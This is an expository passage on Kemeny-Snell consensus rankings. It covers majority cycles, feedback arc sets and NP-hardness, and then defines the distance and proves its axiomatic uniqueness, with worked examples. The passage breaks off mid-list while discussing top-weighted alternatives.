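# Kemeny-Snell consensus rankings: the distance between rankings and the NP-hardness of finding the closest one

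## Rankings, majority cycles and hard problems: the background

A Kemeny-Snell consensus ranking is a single ranking that represents a group whose members have each ranked the same items. It has the smallest total distance to the members' rankings, where the distance between two rankings depends on how many pairs of items they order differently. John Kemeny introduced the idea in "Mathematics without Numbers", a 1959 article in the journal *Daedalus*, and developed it further with J. Laurie Snell in a 1962 book chapter. In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved that finding this ranking is NP-hard, which means that no method can be both fast and correct on every input unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

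According to Young and Levenglick's *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* (1977), Kemeny had in mind a group of experts who rank the same alternatives but disagree, and whose views have to be represented by one ranking. Mirkin and Fenner (2016), in *Tied Rankings, Ordered Partitions, and Weak Orders*, also find ranked data in search engines, in league tables for sports and universities, and in surveys that ask people how strongly they agree with a statement.

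### Ballots and margins

A linear order is a complete ranking without ties. For three items a, b and c, "abc" is short for the linear order with a first, b second and c last. These items have six linear orders: abc, acb, bac, bca, cab and cba. In general, m items have m! linear orders, where m! (m factorial) is the product m × (m − 1) × … × 1.

A weak order is a complete ranking that allows ties. For example, an expert might rank a first and tie b with c, or tie all three. Mirkin and Fenner define a weak order through the relation "at least as high as". Every item must be at least as high as itself, any two items must be comparable in one direction or both, and the relation must be transitive, meaning that if a is at least as high as b, and b is at least as high as c, then a is at least as high as c. They prove that this is equivalent to sorting the items into groups and putting the groups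 in order. A linear order is a weak order in which every group has one member. There are 13 weak orders on three items, six of which are linear.

A profile is a list of rankings, one from each voter. "Voter" is the usual word even when the voters are experts or search engines. Suppose three experts rank abc and two rank bca. The majority margin of a over b is the number of voters who rank a above b minus the number who rank b above a, here 3 − 2 = 1. The margin of a over c is also 1. The margin of b over c is 5, since all five experts rank b above c. Reversing a pair changes the sign of the margin, so the margin of b over a is −1.

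Two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, proposed different ways of picking a winner from such a profile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* treats them as the founders of voting theory. Condorcet proposed electing any item that beats every other item in a pairwise majority vote. Such an item is called the Condorcet winner, and in the five-expert profile it is a. A profile can't have two Condorcet winners, because each would have to beat the other.

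Borda's method gives an item 0 points for each ballot that ranks it last, 1 point for each that ranks it next to last, and so on, and the item with the highest total wins. In the same profile, a gets 6 points, b gets 7 and c gets 2, so b wins even though a majority prefers a to b.

### The majority cycle

The five experts' margins put a above b, a above c and b above c, which gives the complete ranking abc. Majority voting on pairs doesn't always produce a ranking, and it can fail with only three voters, for example when their ballots are abc, bca and cab.

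| Pair | Ballot abc | Ballot bca | Ballot cab | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | a higher | b higher | a higher | a over b, margin 1 |
| b and c | b higher | b higher | c higher | b over c, margin 1 |
| c and a | a higher | c higher | c higher | c over a, margin 1 |

A ranking that followed the first two majorities would put a above b and b above c, and so, by transitivity, a above c. But the third majority prefers c to a, so no ranking agrees with all three. Allowing ties doesn't help, because each majority is strict and a tie would disregard it. The three majorities form a Condorcet cycle, also known as the Condorcet paradox. The cycle can arise even though every ballot is a linear order, because each majority consists of a different pair of voters and no voter belongs to all three.

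The cycle also leaves no Condorcet winner, since each item loses to one other. Borda's count gives every item 3 points, because nothing in the profile favours one item over another.

A Condorcet winner and a cycle can occur together. If we add a fourth item d to the three ballots above and every voter puts it first, d beats every other item, but a, b and c still form a cycle below it, so the majorities still don't give a full ranking. Young and Levenglick note that when there is no Condorcet winner, Condorcet's principle gives no guidance even about first place. The economist Duncan Black suggested electing the Condorcet winner when one exists and using Borda's count otherwise, which Young and Levenglick call "somewhat ad hoc". Kemeny instead asked which ranking is closest to the ballots, which first requires a distance between rankings.

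### Majorities as arrows

The cycle is easier to reason about when drawn as a directed graph, which consists of points, called vertices, and arrows between them, called arcs. Each item is a vertex, and an arc runs from the winner to the loser of each pairwise vote. The ballots abc, bca and cab give a triangle with arcs from a to b, from b to c and from c back to a.

This triangle is a small tournament, meaning a directed graph with exactly one arc between each pair of vertices, like the results of a round-robin contest without draws. If an odd number of voters submit linear orders, the majority graph is a tournament, because they cannot split evenly on a pair. With an even number, some margins may be zero, and those pairs have no arc.

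A feedback arc set is a set of arcs whose removal leaves a directed graph without cycles. In the triangle, any single arc is a feedback arc set. Removing the arc from c to a leaves the path from a to b to c, which gives the ranking abc. This ranking overrules one majority, the one that prefers c to a.

The same connection holds in larger graphs. For any ordering of the vertices in a line, the arcs that point left form a feedback arc set, because a path that only moves right cannot return to its start. Conversely, once all the cycles are gone, the vertices can always be ordered so that every remaining arc points right. Finding the smallest feedback arc set is therefore equivalent to finding the order with the fewest arcs pointing left. In the weighted version, each arc has a weight, such as its majority margin, and the aim is to minimize the total weight of the removed arcs.

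### Why trying every ranking fails

In principle, a computer could list all m! linear orders and keep the best. For 10 items there are 10! = 3,628,800 orders, which a machine testing a billion a second would finish in about 0.004 seconds. For 20 items there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and the same machine would need about 77 years. For 25 items it would need almost 500 million years. The practical difficulty was known before anyone had proved a theorem about it. *A Generalized Network Formulation of the Pairwise Comparison Consensus Ranking Model* (*Management Science*, 1986) reported that existing procedures for Kemeny and Snell's model could handle only small problems.

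A problem can have a huge number of candidate solutions and still be easy. If a tournament on 20 items has no cycles, counting each item's wins over the 190 pairs and sorting by that count gives the correct order out of 20! possibilities. The question is whether a comparable shortcut exists when there are cycles.

Complexity theory defines "shortcut" precisely in terms of how running time grows with the length of the input. By the standard definition, given in Stephen Cook's *The P versus NP Problem* (2022), an algorithm runs in polynomial time if, for some fixed number k, it takes at most nᵏ + k steps on every input of length n. Doubling n multiplies n³ by eight but squares 2ⁿ. Polynomial time is the usual, though imperfect, stand-in for "fast". Cook points out that a program needing n¹⁰⁰ steps could never finish even for n = 10. For problems that arise naturally, however, polynomial time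 and practical speed have mostly coincided.

### Checking an answer and finding one

The theory deals mainly with decision problems, which are yes-or-no questions. In the decision version of the feedback arc set problem, we are given a directed graph and a number k, and the question is whether the graph has a feedback arc set of at most k arcs. The class P contains the decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time.

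NP is the class of decision problems for which every "yes" has a short proof, or certificate, that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. (The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not "non-polynomial".) The feedback arc set problem is in NP, with the list of arcs to remove as the certificate. To check it, an algorithm can remove those arcs, then keep deleting any vertex that no arc points to. If this deletes every vertex, no cycle was left. Otherwise, each remaining vertex still has an arc pointing to it, so there is a cycle. The definition of NP doesn't require a short proof for a "no", and it is far from obvious what short proof could show that no set of k arcs works.

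Every problem in P is also in NP, since an algorithm that can solve a problem quickly does not need a certificate. The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

### What a reduction proves

A reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast (polynomial-time) translation of A's instances into instances of B that sends every "yes" instance to a "yes" instance and every "no" instance to a "no" instance. A fast algorithm for B then yields a fast algorithm for A, because we can translate an instance of A, solve the resulting instance of B, and report the answer. So if A has no fast algorithm, neither does B. To show that a new problem is hard, we therefore reduce a known hard problem *to* it.

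The direction of a reduction is easy to get backwards. Reducing a problem to a hard one doesn't show that the first problem is hard, because an easy problem can be a special case of a hard one. For example, the vertex-deleting procedure above quickly determines whether a graph has a cycle, yet this question reduces to the feedback arc set problem. With the target k = 0, that problem asks whether the graph has no cycles, so swapping "yes" and "no" answers the original question.

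A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, which makes it at least as hard as all of them. It is NP-complete if it is also in NP. Kemeny's problem of finding the closest ranking is not in NP, because it does not have a yes-or-no answer, but it can still be NP-hard. Anyone who could find the closest ranking quickly could also compute its total distance and check whether that is at most k. Finding the closest ranking is therefore at least as hard as the yes-or-no problem of deciding whether some ranking has a total distance of at most k.

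Cook showed in 1971 that all of the infinitely many problems in NP reduce to satisfiability, the question of whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. His proof writes the work of the checking algorithm as a formula, with the unknown certificate as its variables, so that some assignment makes the formula true exactly when some certificate passes the check. Johnson (2012), in *A Brief History of NP-Completeness, 1954–2012*, credits Leonid Levin with introducing the concept of NP-completeness independently. Because reductions chain together, a new problem can be proved NP-hard with one reduction from any problem already known to be NP-hard. Richard Karp used this in 1972 to prove 20 more problems NP-complete, including feedback arc set on general directed graphs. Karp (2010) recalls in an introduction to *Reducibility Among Combinatorial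 Problems* that most of the reductions were easy to find.

### Worst cases, and a question still open

NP-hardness is a claim about the worst case. Cook defines running time as the longest time an algorithm takes on any input of a given length, so a few slow inputs at each length are enough to make it long. If P and NP differ, no algorithm solves an NP-hard problem correctly and in polynomial time on *all* inputs. An algorithm could still be fast on most inputs, a possibility Cook raises. NP-hardness also doesn't matter to a committee ranking five items, which can try all 120 orders.

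It is harder to tell how often real inputs resemble the worst ones. In the mid-1970s Karp tried to explain why simple rules of thumb so often come close to the best solution by analysing their performance on randomly generated instances. The mathematics worked, but there was no way to show that the random instances resembled real ones. Karp wrote in 2010 that the success of many such methods "remains a mystery".

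P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, according to Konstantin Kakaes's 3 December report in *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI. Anthropic and OpenAI had just announced proofs that two related classes, VP and VNP, are different. These classes concern calculations with a wider range of values than 0 and 1. Many experts had regarded that result as a step to take before P versus NP, but it does not settle the question.

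The refutation, in October 2026, of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a restricted form of satisfiability needs exponential time, did not settle whether P equals NP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow still listed P versus NP among the unsolved problems in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), and predicted that the algorithm behind the refutation would never beat the satisfiability solvers already in use. Most complexity theorists, including Fortnow, believe that P and NP differ, but he observes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that even if this were proved, software could still work well on the problems people care about.

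## Counting reversals and half-reversals: the distance defined

The Kemeny-Snell distance compares two rankings of the same items one pair at a time. A reversal is a pair that the two rankings put in opposite strict orders, and it adds 2 to the distance. A half-reversal is a pair that one ranking ties and the other orders strictly, and it adds 1. A pair adds nothing if both rankings put the same item higher, or if both tie the two items. So

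distance = 2 × (number of reversals) + (number of half-reversals).

For example, let R be the ranking with a first, b and c tied for second, and d last. Let R′ be the linear order badc. The four items form six pairs.

| Pair | R | R′ | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | a higher | b higher | 2 |
| a and c | a higher | a higher | 0 |
| a and d | a higher | a higher | 0 |
| b and c | tied | b higher | 1 |
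| b and d | b higher | b higher | 0 |
| c and d | c higher | d higher | 2 |

The distance is 2 + 1 + 2 = 5.

Every pair has the same weight. Swapping the top two items of a linear order gives a ranking at distance 2, and so does swapping the bottom two, even if the committee cares mainly about first place. Moving an item further increases the distance because the item passes more of the others. Moving the last of m items to the top reverses m − 1 pairs. Akbari and Escobedo (2023), in *Beyond kemeny rank aggregation*, list several later distances that weight pairs or positions differently.

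### Two other formulas

We can also write a weak order as a list of ordered pairs, where (x, y) means that x is at least as high as y. A strict preference puts one ordered pair on the list and a tie puts two. Leaving out the pairs of an item with itself, which are in every weak order, the lists for the example are:

- R: (a,b), (a,c), (a,d), (b,c), (c,b), (b,d), (c,d)
- R′: (b,a), (b,c), (b,d), (a,c), (a,d), (d,c)

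The ordered pairs (a,b), (c,b) and (c,d) are only in R, and (b,a) and (d,c) are only in R′, so the total is 3 + 2 = 5, the same as before. Can and Storcken (2013) use this count as their definition in *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance*. The two counts agree because a reversal leaves one unmatched ordered pair on each list, adding 2, while a half-reversal leaves only the extra ordered pair of the tie, adding 1.

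Kemeny's own formula uses matrices. In 1938 the statistician Maurice Kendall had represented a ranking by a square table with a row and a column for each item. The entry is 1 if the row item is above the column item, −1 if it is below, and 0 if the two are tied or are the same item. For the pairs ab, ac, ad, bc, bd and cd, in that order, the entries are:

- R: 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1
- R′: −1, 1, 1, 1, 1, −1

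The absolute differences are 2, 0, 0, 1, 0 and 2, which again add up to 5. *Condorcet-type properties of the linear ordering problem with ties* (Kawashima and Sukegawa, 2026) defines the distance this way, with one term for each unordered pair. Mirkin and Fenner prove that the matrix formula and the count of unmatched ordered pairs always give the same result. They find this surprising because a matrix entry can take three values, while an ordered pair is either in a list or not.

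### A factor of two

The full matrix contains every pair twice (once in row a, column b and once in row b, column a), so adding up the differences over the whole matrix gives 10 in the example instead of 5. Many authors sum over the whole matrix and multiply by ½, including Romano, Coraggio and colleagues (2026) in *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets*.

With that factor, each *entry* of the matrix contributes 1 for a reversal and ½ for a half-reversal. *Egalitarianism in the rank aggregation problem* (2014) explains the distance this way and reminds readers that (A, B) and (B, A) count separately. Anyone who mistakenly counts each pair once gets 2.5 for the example. Akbari and Escobedo's article contains a similar mistake. It gives the standard formula, but the next sentence says that the distance between rankings without ties is the number of reversals, when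 the formula gives twice that number. Applying an author's formula to the orders ab and ba is a quick way to check which unit the author uses, since the Kemeny-Snell distance between them is 2.

The unit does not affect which ranking is closest to a profile, since halving every distance halves every total, but it matters when a result states a threshold or a bound.

### Linear orders and swaps

Two linear orders have no half-reversals, so their Kemeny-Snell distance is twice the number of reversals. Most work on computation uses the number of reversals itself, which is known as the Kendall tau distance or swap distance. It is called the swap distance because it is also the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring items that turns one order into the other.

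To see why, suppose the two orders have k reversals. Swapping two neighbours changes the relative order of only those two items, so each swap removes at most one reversal. Turning one order into the other therefore takes at least k swaps.

If the two orders differ by k reversals, k swaps of neighbouring items are also enough to turn one into the other. As long as the current order differs from the target, it has two neighbours that the target puts the other way round. If it had none, every item would be above its lower neighbour in the target too, and by transitivity the two orders would be identical. Swapping such a pair removes one reversal and creates none, so no reversals remain after k swaps.

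Cicirello (2019), in *Kendall Tau Sequence Distance*, gives a four-item example which, written in letters, is the distance from cadb to bdca. The two orders agree only that c is above a, so five of the six pairs are reversals. Five swaps of neighbours turn the first order into the second: cadb becomes cdab, then cdba, dcba, dbca and bdca. Bubble sort, a simple sorting method, also works by swapping neighbours, and some authors call the measure the bubble sort distance.

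When rankings contain ties, the number of reversals may not equal the number of swaps needed to turn one ranking into the other. Cicirello compares two rankings of seven items, each divided into three ordered groups, where a group can be a single item or several tied items. The rankings have eight reversals, but four exchanges between neighbouring groups turn one into the other. Moving an item into another group changes its relation to everything in both groups, so one exchange can affect many pairs.

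### Measuring is fast

Checking all m(m − 1)/2 pairs computes the distance in polynomial time, and sorting makes it faster. For two linear orders, if we number the items 1 to m according to the first order and write the second as a list of these numbers, a reversal is a pair in which the larger number comes before the smaller one. Merge sort, which sorts the two halves of a list separately and then merges them, can count these pairs as it goes. Whenever it takes a number from the right half while larger numbers remain in the left half, it adds the count of those larger numbers to the total. The running time grows roughly like m log m.

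Bansal and Fernández-Baca (2008), in *Computing Distances Between Partial Rankings*, adapted the method to rankings with ties. They find the half-reversals separately, by counting the pairs within each tied group of one ranking and subtracting those that are also tied in the other. In the example, R ties only b and c, and R′ has no ties, so there is one half-reversal. Counting reversals is especially fast when one of the rankings has few groups, as when reviewers rate hotels from 0 to 5. Measuring how far a given ranking is from the ballots is not what makes a consensus ranking hard to find.

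### The largest and smallest distances

Each pair adds at most 2 to the distance, and m items form m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the distance is at most m(m − 1). Two rankings reach this maximum only if every pair is a reversal, which means one is a linear order and the other is its reverse. For four items the maximum is 12. The ranking that ties all items is at half the maximum distance from any linear order, because every pair is a half-reversal. Mirkin and Fenner work out this case for three items, where the distance is 3 and the maximum is 6.

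If ties are allowed, the smallest distance between two different rankings is 1. In the example, R and the linear order abcd are 1 apart because they differ only on b and c, which R ties. Without ties, each reversal adds 2, so all distances are even and two different orders are at least 2 apart. Kemeny and Snell fixed the scale by requiring the smallest positive distance to be 1, one of the axioms that single out this distance. This is why their distance is double the swap distance when there are no ties.

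### Why a tie counts exactly half

With only two items there are three weak orders: ab, ba and the tie. Swapping the names of a and b turns ab into ba and leaves the tie unchanged, so if the distance doesn't depend on names, the tie must be equally far from both strict orders. If the tie also lies on a shortest route from ab to ba, the two equal steps add up to the whole distance, so a half-reversal counts as half a reversal. One could reject this second condition by holding, for instance, that refusing to choose is more than half a reversal away from either preference, and some of the distances below do place the tie further away.

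The same reasoning covers longer rankings. Breaking the tie in R gives either abcd or acbd. The Kemeny-Snell distance from R′ is 4 to abcd, since the two orders have two reversals, and 6 to acbd. The distance from R′ to R is 5, midway between them. Can and Storcken use this construction in their proof, where a weak order is midway between the linear order that breaks all its ties in agreement with a given order and the one that breaks them all against it.

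The distance also has a statistical interpretation. Suppose we compare a weak order with a linear order and break the weak order's ties at random, with every way of breaking them equally likely. Each tied pair then agrees with the linear order half the time, so the average distance is exactly the Kemeny-Snell distance. This interpretation fails if both rankings have ties, because random tie-breaking would often make the rankings disagree on a pair they both tie, whereas Kemeny and Snell count a shared tie as full agreement.

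### Other prices for a tie

In *Comparing Partial Rankings* (2006), Ronald Fagin and four co-authors made the weight of a half-reversal adjustable. Their distance is the number of reversals plus p times the number of half-reversals, where the penalty parameter p is a number from 0 to 1. The distance between R and R′ is 2 + p. With p = ½, it is 2.5, half the Kemeny-Snell distance.

Not every p gives a metric, the mathematical term for a well-behaved distance. A metric must be zero only between identical objects and the same in both directions. It must also satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third object is never shorter than the direct route. The direct distance from ab to ba is 1, and the detour through the tie has length 2p, so the inequality fails if p is below ½. Since the distance is a sum over pairs, we can check each pair separately, and the only other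 kind of detour, through the opposite strict order, is never shorter than the direct route. The triangle inequality therefore holds for every p from ½ to 1, and Kemeny and Snell's choice of ½ is the lowest such value.

Akbari and Escobedo report that for p between 0 and ½ the measure is still a "near metric". In *Comparing top k lists* (2003), Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar use this idea for measures that stay between two constant multiples of a true metric. Here the metric can be the version with p = ½, because lowering p below ½ reduces the total, but never to less than 2p times its value at p = ½.

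At p = 0 ties add nothing to the distance, so different rankings can be at distance zero. Brandenburg, Gleißner and Hofmeier (2011), in *Comparing and Aggregating Partial Orders with Kendall Tau Distances*, study a measure with the same effect, the swap distance between the closest tie-broken versions of the two rankings. Under both measures, the ranking that ties everything is at distance zero from every linear order, including two that are each other's reverse. The Hausdorff distance is the largest swap distance from any tie-broken version of either ranking to the nearest tie-broken version of the other. For R and R′ it is 3, the swap distance from acbd to badc. Unlike the closest-version measure, it is a metric.

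Some methods use p = 1, so that a half-reversal counts as much as a reversal. Romano and colleagues point out that several methods described as "rank aggregation with ties" do this, and so solve a different problem from Kemeny's. This can change which of two rankings is closer to a third. For example, the ranking that ties all three items differs from abc by three half-reversals, while bca differs from abc by two reversals. The all-tied ranking is closer to abc by the Kemeny-Snell distance (3 against 4), but bca is closer with p = 1 (2 against 3).

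### Correlation coefficients

Statisticians often measure agreement with a correlation, which is 1 for identical linear orders and −1 for reversed ones. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same strict order minus the number of reversals, all divided by the total number of pairs. For linear orders, tau is the swap distance on another scale.

Under the original formula, a pair that both rankings tie adds nothing to the numerator but still counts in the denominator, so the correlation of R with itself is 5/6 rather than 1. Mirkin and Fenner describe a version that treats the two Kendall matrices as lists of numbers and computes their ordinary correlation. This makes the correlation of R with itself 1, but the ranking that ties everything has a matrix of zeros, so for that ranking the formula gives zero divided by zero.

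Edward Emond and David Mason proposed a coefficient in 2002 that avoids both problems. Romano and colleagues give it as 1 − 2d/(m(m − 1)), where d is the Kemeny-Snell distance. Minimizing total distance to a profile is therefore the same as maximizing the average of this coefficient, and software can use either. For R and R′, the coefficient is 1 − 10/12 = 1/6.

### Ties and missing comparisons

A tie is a judgement that two items are equally good. Emond and Mason call it a "positive statement of agreement". A missing comparison means the voter made no judgement, for example because they had seen only one of two films. Ties are also transitive, so if a is tied with c and c with b, then a must be tied with b. Missing comparisons need not be transitive, since a voter may rank a above b and have no opinion on how c compares with either.

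The formulas above agree for all weak orders, but not when comparisons can be missing. The only neutral entry in a Kendall matrix is 0, so a missing comparison would be at distance 0 from a tie. In the list of ordered pairs, a tie has two entries and a missing comparison has none, so the distance between them is 2, the same as between ranking a above b and ranking b above a.

Cook, Kress and Seiford (1986), in *An axiomatic approach to distance on partial orderings*, chose a value between these. They enter 1 for a preference, ½ in both directions for a tie, and 0 in both directions for a missing comparison, then sum the differences over the whole matrix. The orders ab and ba are 2 apart. The tie and the missing comparison are each 1 from either order and 1 from each other. On weak orders, the result is the Kemeny-Snell distance. The value of 1 between a tie and a missing comparison depends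 on an extra axiom, that deleting a tie changes a ranking by the same distance as deleting a strict preference. The axiom is reasonable, but Kemeny and Snell's treatment of complete rankings doesn't require it.

Real ballots usually leave out some items. Suppose a survey asks people to rank the three news sources they trust most out of seven. Of the 21 pairs, 3 are between ranked sources, 12 are between a ranked and an unranked source, and 6 are between unranked sources. Romano and colleagues distinguish three conventions for handling these pairs. The first counts only the 3 pairs in which the voter ranked both items, which suits film ratings, where an omission means that the viewer hasn't seen the film. The second places all the unranked items in a tie at the bottom and counts all 21 pairs. The third counts 15 pairs, leaving out the 6 between unranked sources.

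Treating those 6 pairs as ties doesn't affect the choice of consensus if it must be a linear order. Every linear order has a half-reversal with each artificial tie, so these ties add the same amount to every candidate ranking's total distance. If the consensus may contain ties, however, the artificial ones favour rankings that tie the items few people mentioned, regardless of the preferences of the voters who did mention them.

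## The axioms and why only one distance satisfies them

Kemeny listed conditions that any reasonable distance between rankings should meet, and found that only one distance meets them all: twice the number of reversals plus the number of half-reversals. He published these axioms in 1959. The proof followed in 1962, in the second chapter of Kemeny and Snell's textbook *Mathematical Models in the Social Sciences*, which the MIT Press reissued in 1978.

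In the table, R, S and T are weak orders of the same items, and d is the unknown distance.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Different rankings are a positive distance apart, direction doesn't matter, and no detour is a shortcut | d(R,S) ≥ 0, with d(R,S) = 0 exactly when R = S; d(R,S) = d(S,R); d(R,T) ≤ d(R,S) + d(S,T) |
| Additivity | Stopping at a ranking between two others adds no length | If S is between R and T, then d(R,T) = d(R,S) + d(S,T) |
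| Neutrality | Renaming the items in both rankings changes nothing | d(πR,πS) = d(R,S) for every renaming π |
| Reducibility | Deleting a top part or bottom part that both rankings share changes nothing | If R is U, R₀, V from top to bottom, and S is U, S₀, V, then d(R,S) = d(R₀,S₀) |
| Unit | The smallest positive distance is 1 | The minimum of d(R,S) over all R ≠ S is 1 |

The division into five axioms follows Can and Storcken, who call additivity "betweenness" and the unit axiom "normalization". Mirkin and Fenner count four because they make additivity part of the metric axiom. Their version of additivity is stronger, since it also requires the two sides to be equal *only* when S is between R and T. The uniqueness proof needs just the weaker version in the table.

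### When one ranking is between two others

Additivity does most of the work, and its content depends on what "between" means. Kemeny and Snell defined it one pair at a time. For S to be between R and T, it must obey these rules on every pair of items a and b:

| R and T | S |
|---|---|
| Both put a above b | Must put a above b |
| One puts a above b, the other ties them | May put a above b or tie them |
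| Both tie a and b | Must tie them |
| They put a and b in opposite strict orders | May do anything |

If each ranking is written as a list of ordered pairs, S is between R and T when its list contains every pair that is on both of their lists and no pair that is on neither, that is, R ∩ T ⊆ S ⊆ R ∪ T. The only rankings between abc and bac are those two and the one that ties a and b above c. All 13 weak orders of three items are between abc and cba, because those two disagree on every pair.

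A ranking between two others keeps whatever they agree on, and every preference it expresses appears in at least one of them. Bhattacharya and Gravel (2021), in *Is the preference of the majority representative?*, also require distances to be additive over such "in-between" preferences.

The Kemeny-Snell distance is additive in this sense. Kendall's matrices give each pair an entry of 1, 0 or −1, and the four rules amount to requiring that S's entry lie within the range from R's entry to T's. The difference between R's and S's entries and the difference between S's and T's then add up to the difference between R's and T's. This holds for each pair, so it holds for the total. If S breaks a rule on some pair, the two differences for that pair add up to more than the direct difference, and no other pair can make up for the excess, so Mirkin and Fenner's stronger version also holds.

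The count also satisfies the other axioms. It does not depend on names, a pair on which both rankings agree adds nothing to it, and a single half-reversal gives the smallest positive distance, 1. So at least one distance satisfies all five axioms, and it remains to show that no other does.

### Every swap costs the same

The proof starts with linear orders. Let cⱼ be the distance between two orders that differ only by a swap of the items in positions j and j + 1. By neutrality, this distance can depend on j but not on which items are swapped, since renaming the items turns any swap at position j into any other swap there.

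With reducibility, the costs are equal at once. If we delete everything above and below the two items, every swap becomes the swap from xy to yx. But Can and Storcken get the same result without reducibility, by comparing two routes from xyz to zyx:

| Route | Positions of the swaps | Cost | Cost if c₁ = 2 and c₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xyz, yxz, yzx, zyx | 1, 2, 1 | c₁ + c₂ + c₁ | 5 |
| xyz, xzy, zxy, zyx | 2, 1, 2 | c₂ + c₁ + c₂ | 4 |

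Neither route swaps the same pair twice, so every order on a route lies between any order before it and any order after it. By additivity, the distances along each route must add up to d(xyz,zyx). Therefore c₁ + c₂ + c₁ = c₂ + c₁ + c₂, so c₁ = c₂.

The last column shows what happens when swaps have unequal weights. Suppose swapping the top two items has weight 2, swapping the bottom two has weight 1, and the distance between two rankings is the smallest total weight of swaps that turns one into the other. Then xyz and zyx are 4 apart. But yxz is between them, at distance 2 from xyz and 3 from zyx, which adds up to 5. The distance is still a metric, but it is not additive.

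In a longer ranking, the same argument applies to any three neighbouring items while the rest stay fixed, so c₂ = c₃, c₃ = c₄ and so on down the list. Swapping any two neighbours therefore moves a ranking the same distance, c.

If two linear orders differ by k reversals, a chain of k swaps turns one into the other, as shown earlier. No pair changes twice, so additivity applies along the whole chain and the distance between the two orders is k × c.

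### Mirror images and ties

Now let P be a linear order and R a weak order with ties. Break every tie in R the way P orders the items, and call the result P⁺. Break every tie the opposite way and call that P⁻. The rankings P, P⁺, R and P⁻, in that order, form another chain in which each is between its predecessors and successors. Additivity gives two equations:

d(P,R) = d(P,P⁺) + d(P⁺,R)

d(P,P⁻) = d(P,P⁺) + d(P⁺,R) + d(R,P⁻)

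P⁺ and P⁻ are mirror images around R. They list the items of each tied group in opposite orders, so a renaming that flips each group turns P⁺ into P⁻ and leaves R unchanged. By neutrality and symmetry, d(P⁺,R) = d(R,P⁻). Combining the equations gives

d(P,R) = ½ × [d(P,P⁺) + d(P,P⁻)].

Both distances on the right are between linear orders, so we already know them. When R is the earlier example, with b and c tied between a and d, and P is badc, the two distances are 2c and 3c, so d(P,R) = 2.5c. The two reversals contribute 2c, and the half-reversal contributes c/2.

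The case of two rankings that both have ties needs more care. Suppose R puts a first and ties b with c, while S ties a with b and puts c last. The trick is to extend the chain at both ends with linear orders. At R's end, we break R's tie *against* S, which puts b above c, and get acb. At S's end, we break S's tie against R and get bac. The chain acb, R, S, bac never turns back on any pair, so

d(acb,bac) = d(acb,R) + d(R,S) + d(S,bac).

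The orders acb and bac differ by two reversals, so the left side is 2c. The first and last terms on the right are c/2 each, which leaves d(R,S) = c, the correct value for two half-reversals. If R and S also both tie some pair, any linear order P can break the tie, with one end of the chain following P and the other reversing it.

Can and Storcken correctly describe this construction in words as breaking ties "away from" the other ranking, but the set formulas in their 2013 version put b above c in the extension of R, as S does. Breaking ties towards the other ranking would turn both R and S into abc, and the equation would then give d(R,S) = −c. The proof works once the formulas are changed to break ties away from the other ranking.

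Only the scale is left to determine. One half-reversal gives the smallest positive distance, c/2, so the unit axiom makes c equal to 2. If rankings can't have ties, the smallest positive distance is c, so the axiom makes c equal to 1 and the result is the swap distance. *An Axiomatic Approach to Constructing Distances for Rank Comparison and Aggregation* (Farnoud and Milenkovic, 2014) states the theorem in this form.

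### One axiom too many

The proof does not use reducibility. The metric, additivity, neutrality and unit conditions leave only one possible distance, which also satisfies reducibility, so reducibility follows from the other four conditions. Its redundancy was hard to see because Kemeny and Snell had used reducibility in almost every lemma. Their book lists three possible outcomes for a set of axioms: nothing satisfies them, exactly one thing does, or several do. Can and Storcken add that some of the axioms may also be redundant.

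Farnoud and Milenkovic found the same redundancy for linear orders and called it "rather surprising". They conjectured that it also holds for rankings with ties. Can and Storcken had proved this in a 2013 memorandum by the time Farnoud and Milenkovic's article appeared.

Can and Storcken do not need reducibility because they apply the unit axiom to every set of items separately. If the axiom fixed the scale only for two items, a distance could use one scale for two items and another for three, and reducibility would be needed to keep the scales the same.

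To show that none of the other four axioms is redundant, Can and Storcken give a function for each one that violates it and satisfies the rest:

- Counting every pair that includes a certain item a twice violates neutrality. The distance from abc to bac is 4, but the distance from bca to cba, the same swap under other names, is 2. The example needs at least three items, since with two items every pair includes a.
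- Setting the distance between any two different rankings to 1 violates additivity. From abc to bca by way of bac is two steps of length 1, yet the direct distance is also 1.
- Doubling the Kemeny-Snell distance violates only the unit axiom.
- With two items, let the distance from either strict order to the tie be 1, but the distance from the tie to either strict order be 2. This violates symmetry, which is part of the metric axiom. For additivity to hold, the distance between the strict orders must be 3 in both directions, although the paper sets it to 3 in only one.

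Can and Storcken conclude in the abstract of the 2018 journal version that the distance is "much less demanding than it seems". There are fewer axioms to defend, four instead of five. But those four imply the fifth, reducibility, so anyone who rejects reducibility must also reject at least one of the others.

### Giving the top of the list more weight

A serious objection to reducibility is that it makes a disagreement equally large wherever it occurs in the ranking. For example, abcdef and abcfed must be as far apart as defabc and fedabc. Farnoud and Milenkovic wanted a distance that gives more weight to changes near the top. They used an Economist Intelligence Unit list of the best cities to live in, which began with Melbourne, Vienna, Vancouver, Toronto and Calgary. Exchanging Melbourne and Vienna changes the winner, while a reader may have to look carefully to notice an exchange of Toronto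 and Calgary, yet the swap distance is 1 in both cases. The difference can be measured in web search, where the first result gets far more clicks than the second and the gaps lower down are much smaller.

Dropping reducibility seems like the obvious remedy, but it changes nothing, since the two routes from xyz to zyx force equal costs anyway. Additivity has to give way. Farnoud and Milenkovic, who work with linear orders, replace Kemeny's axioms with three weaker ones:

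1. The distance satisfies the metric conditions, except that two different orders may be at distance 0.
2. It is neutral.
3. If two orders differ on more than one pair, then *some* other order between them satisfies d(R,T) = d(R,S) + d(S,T).

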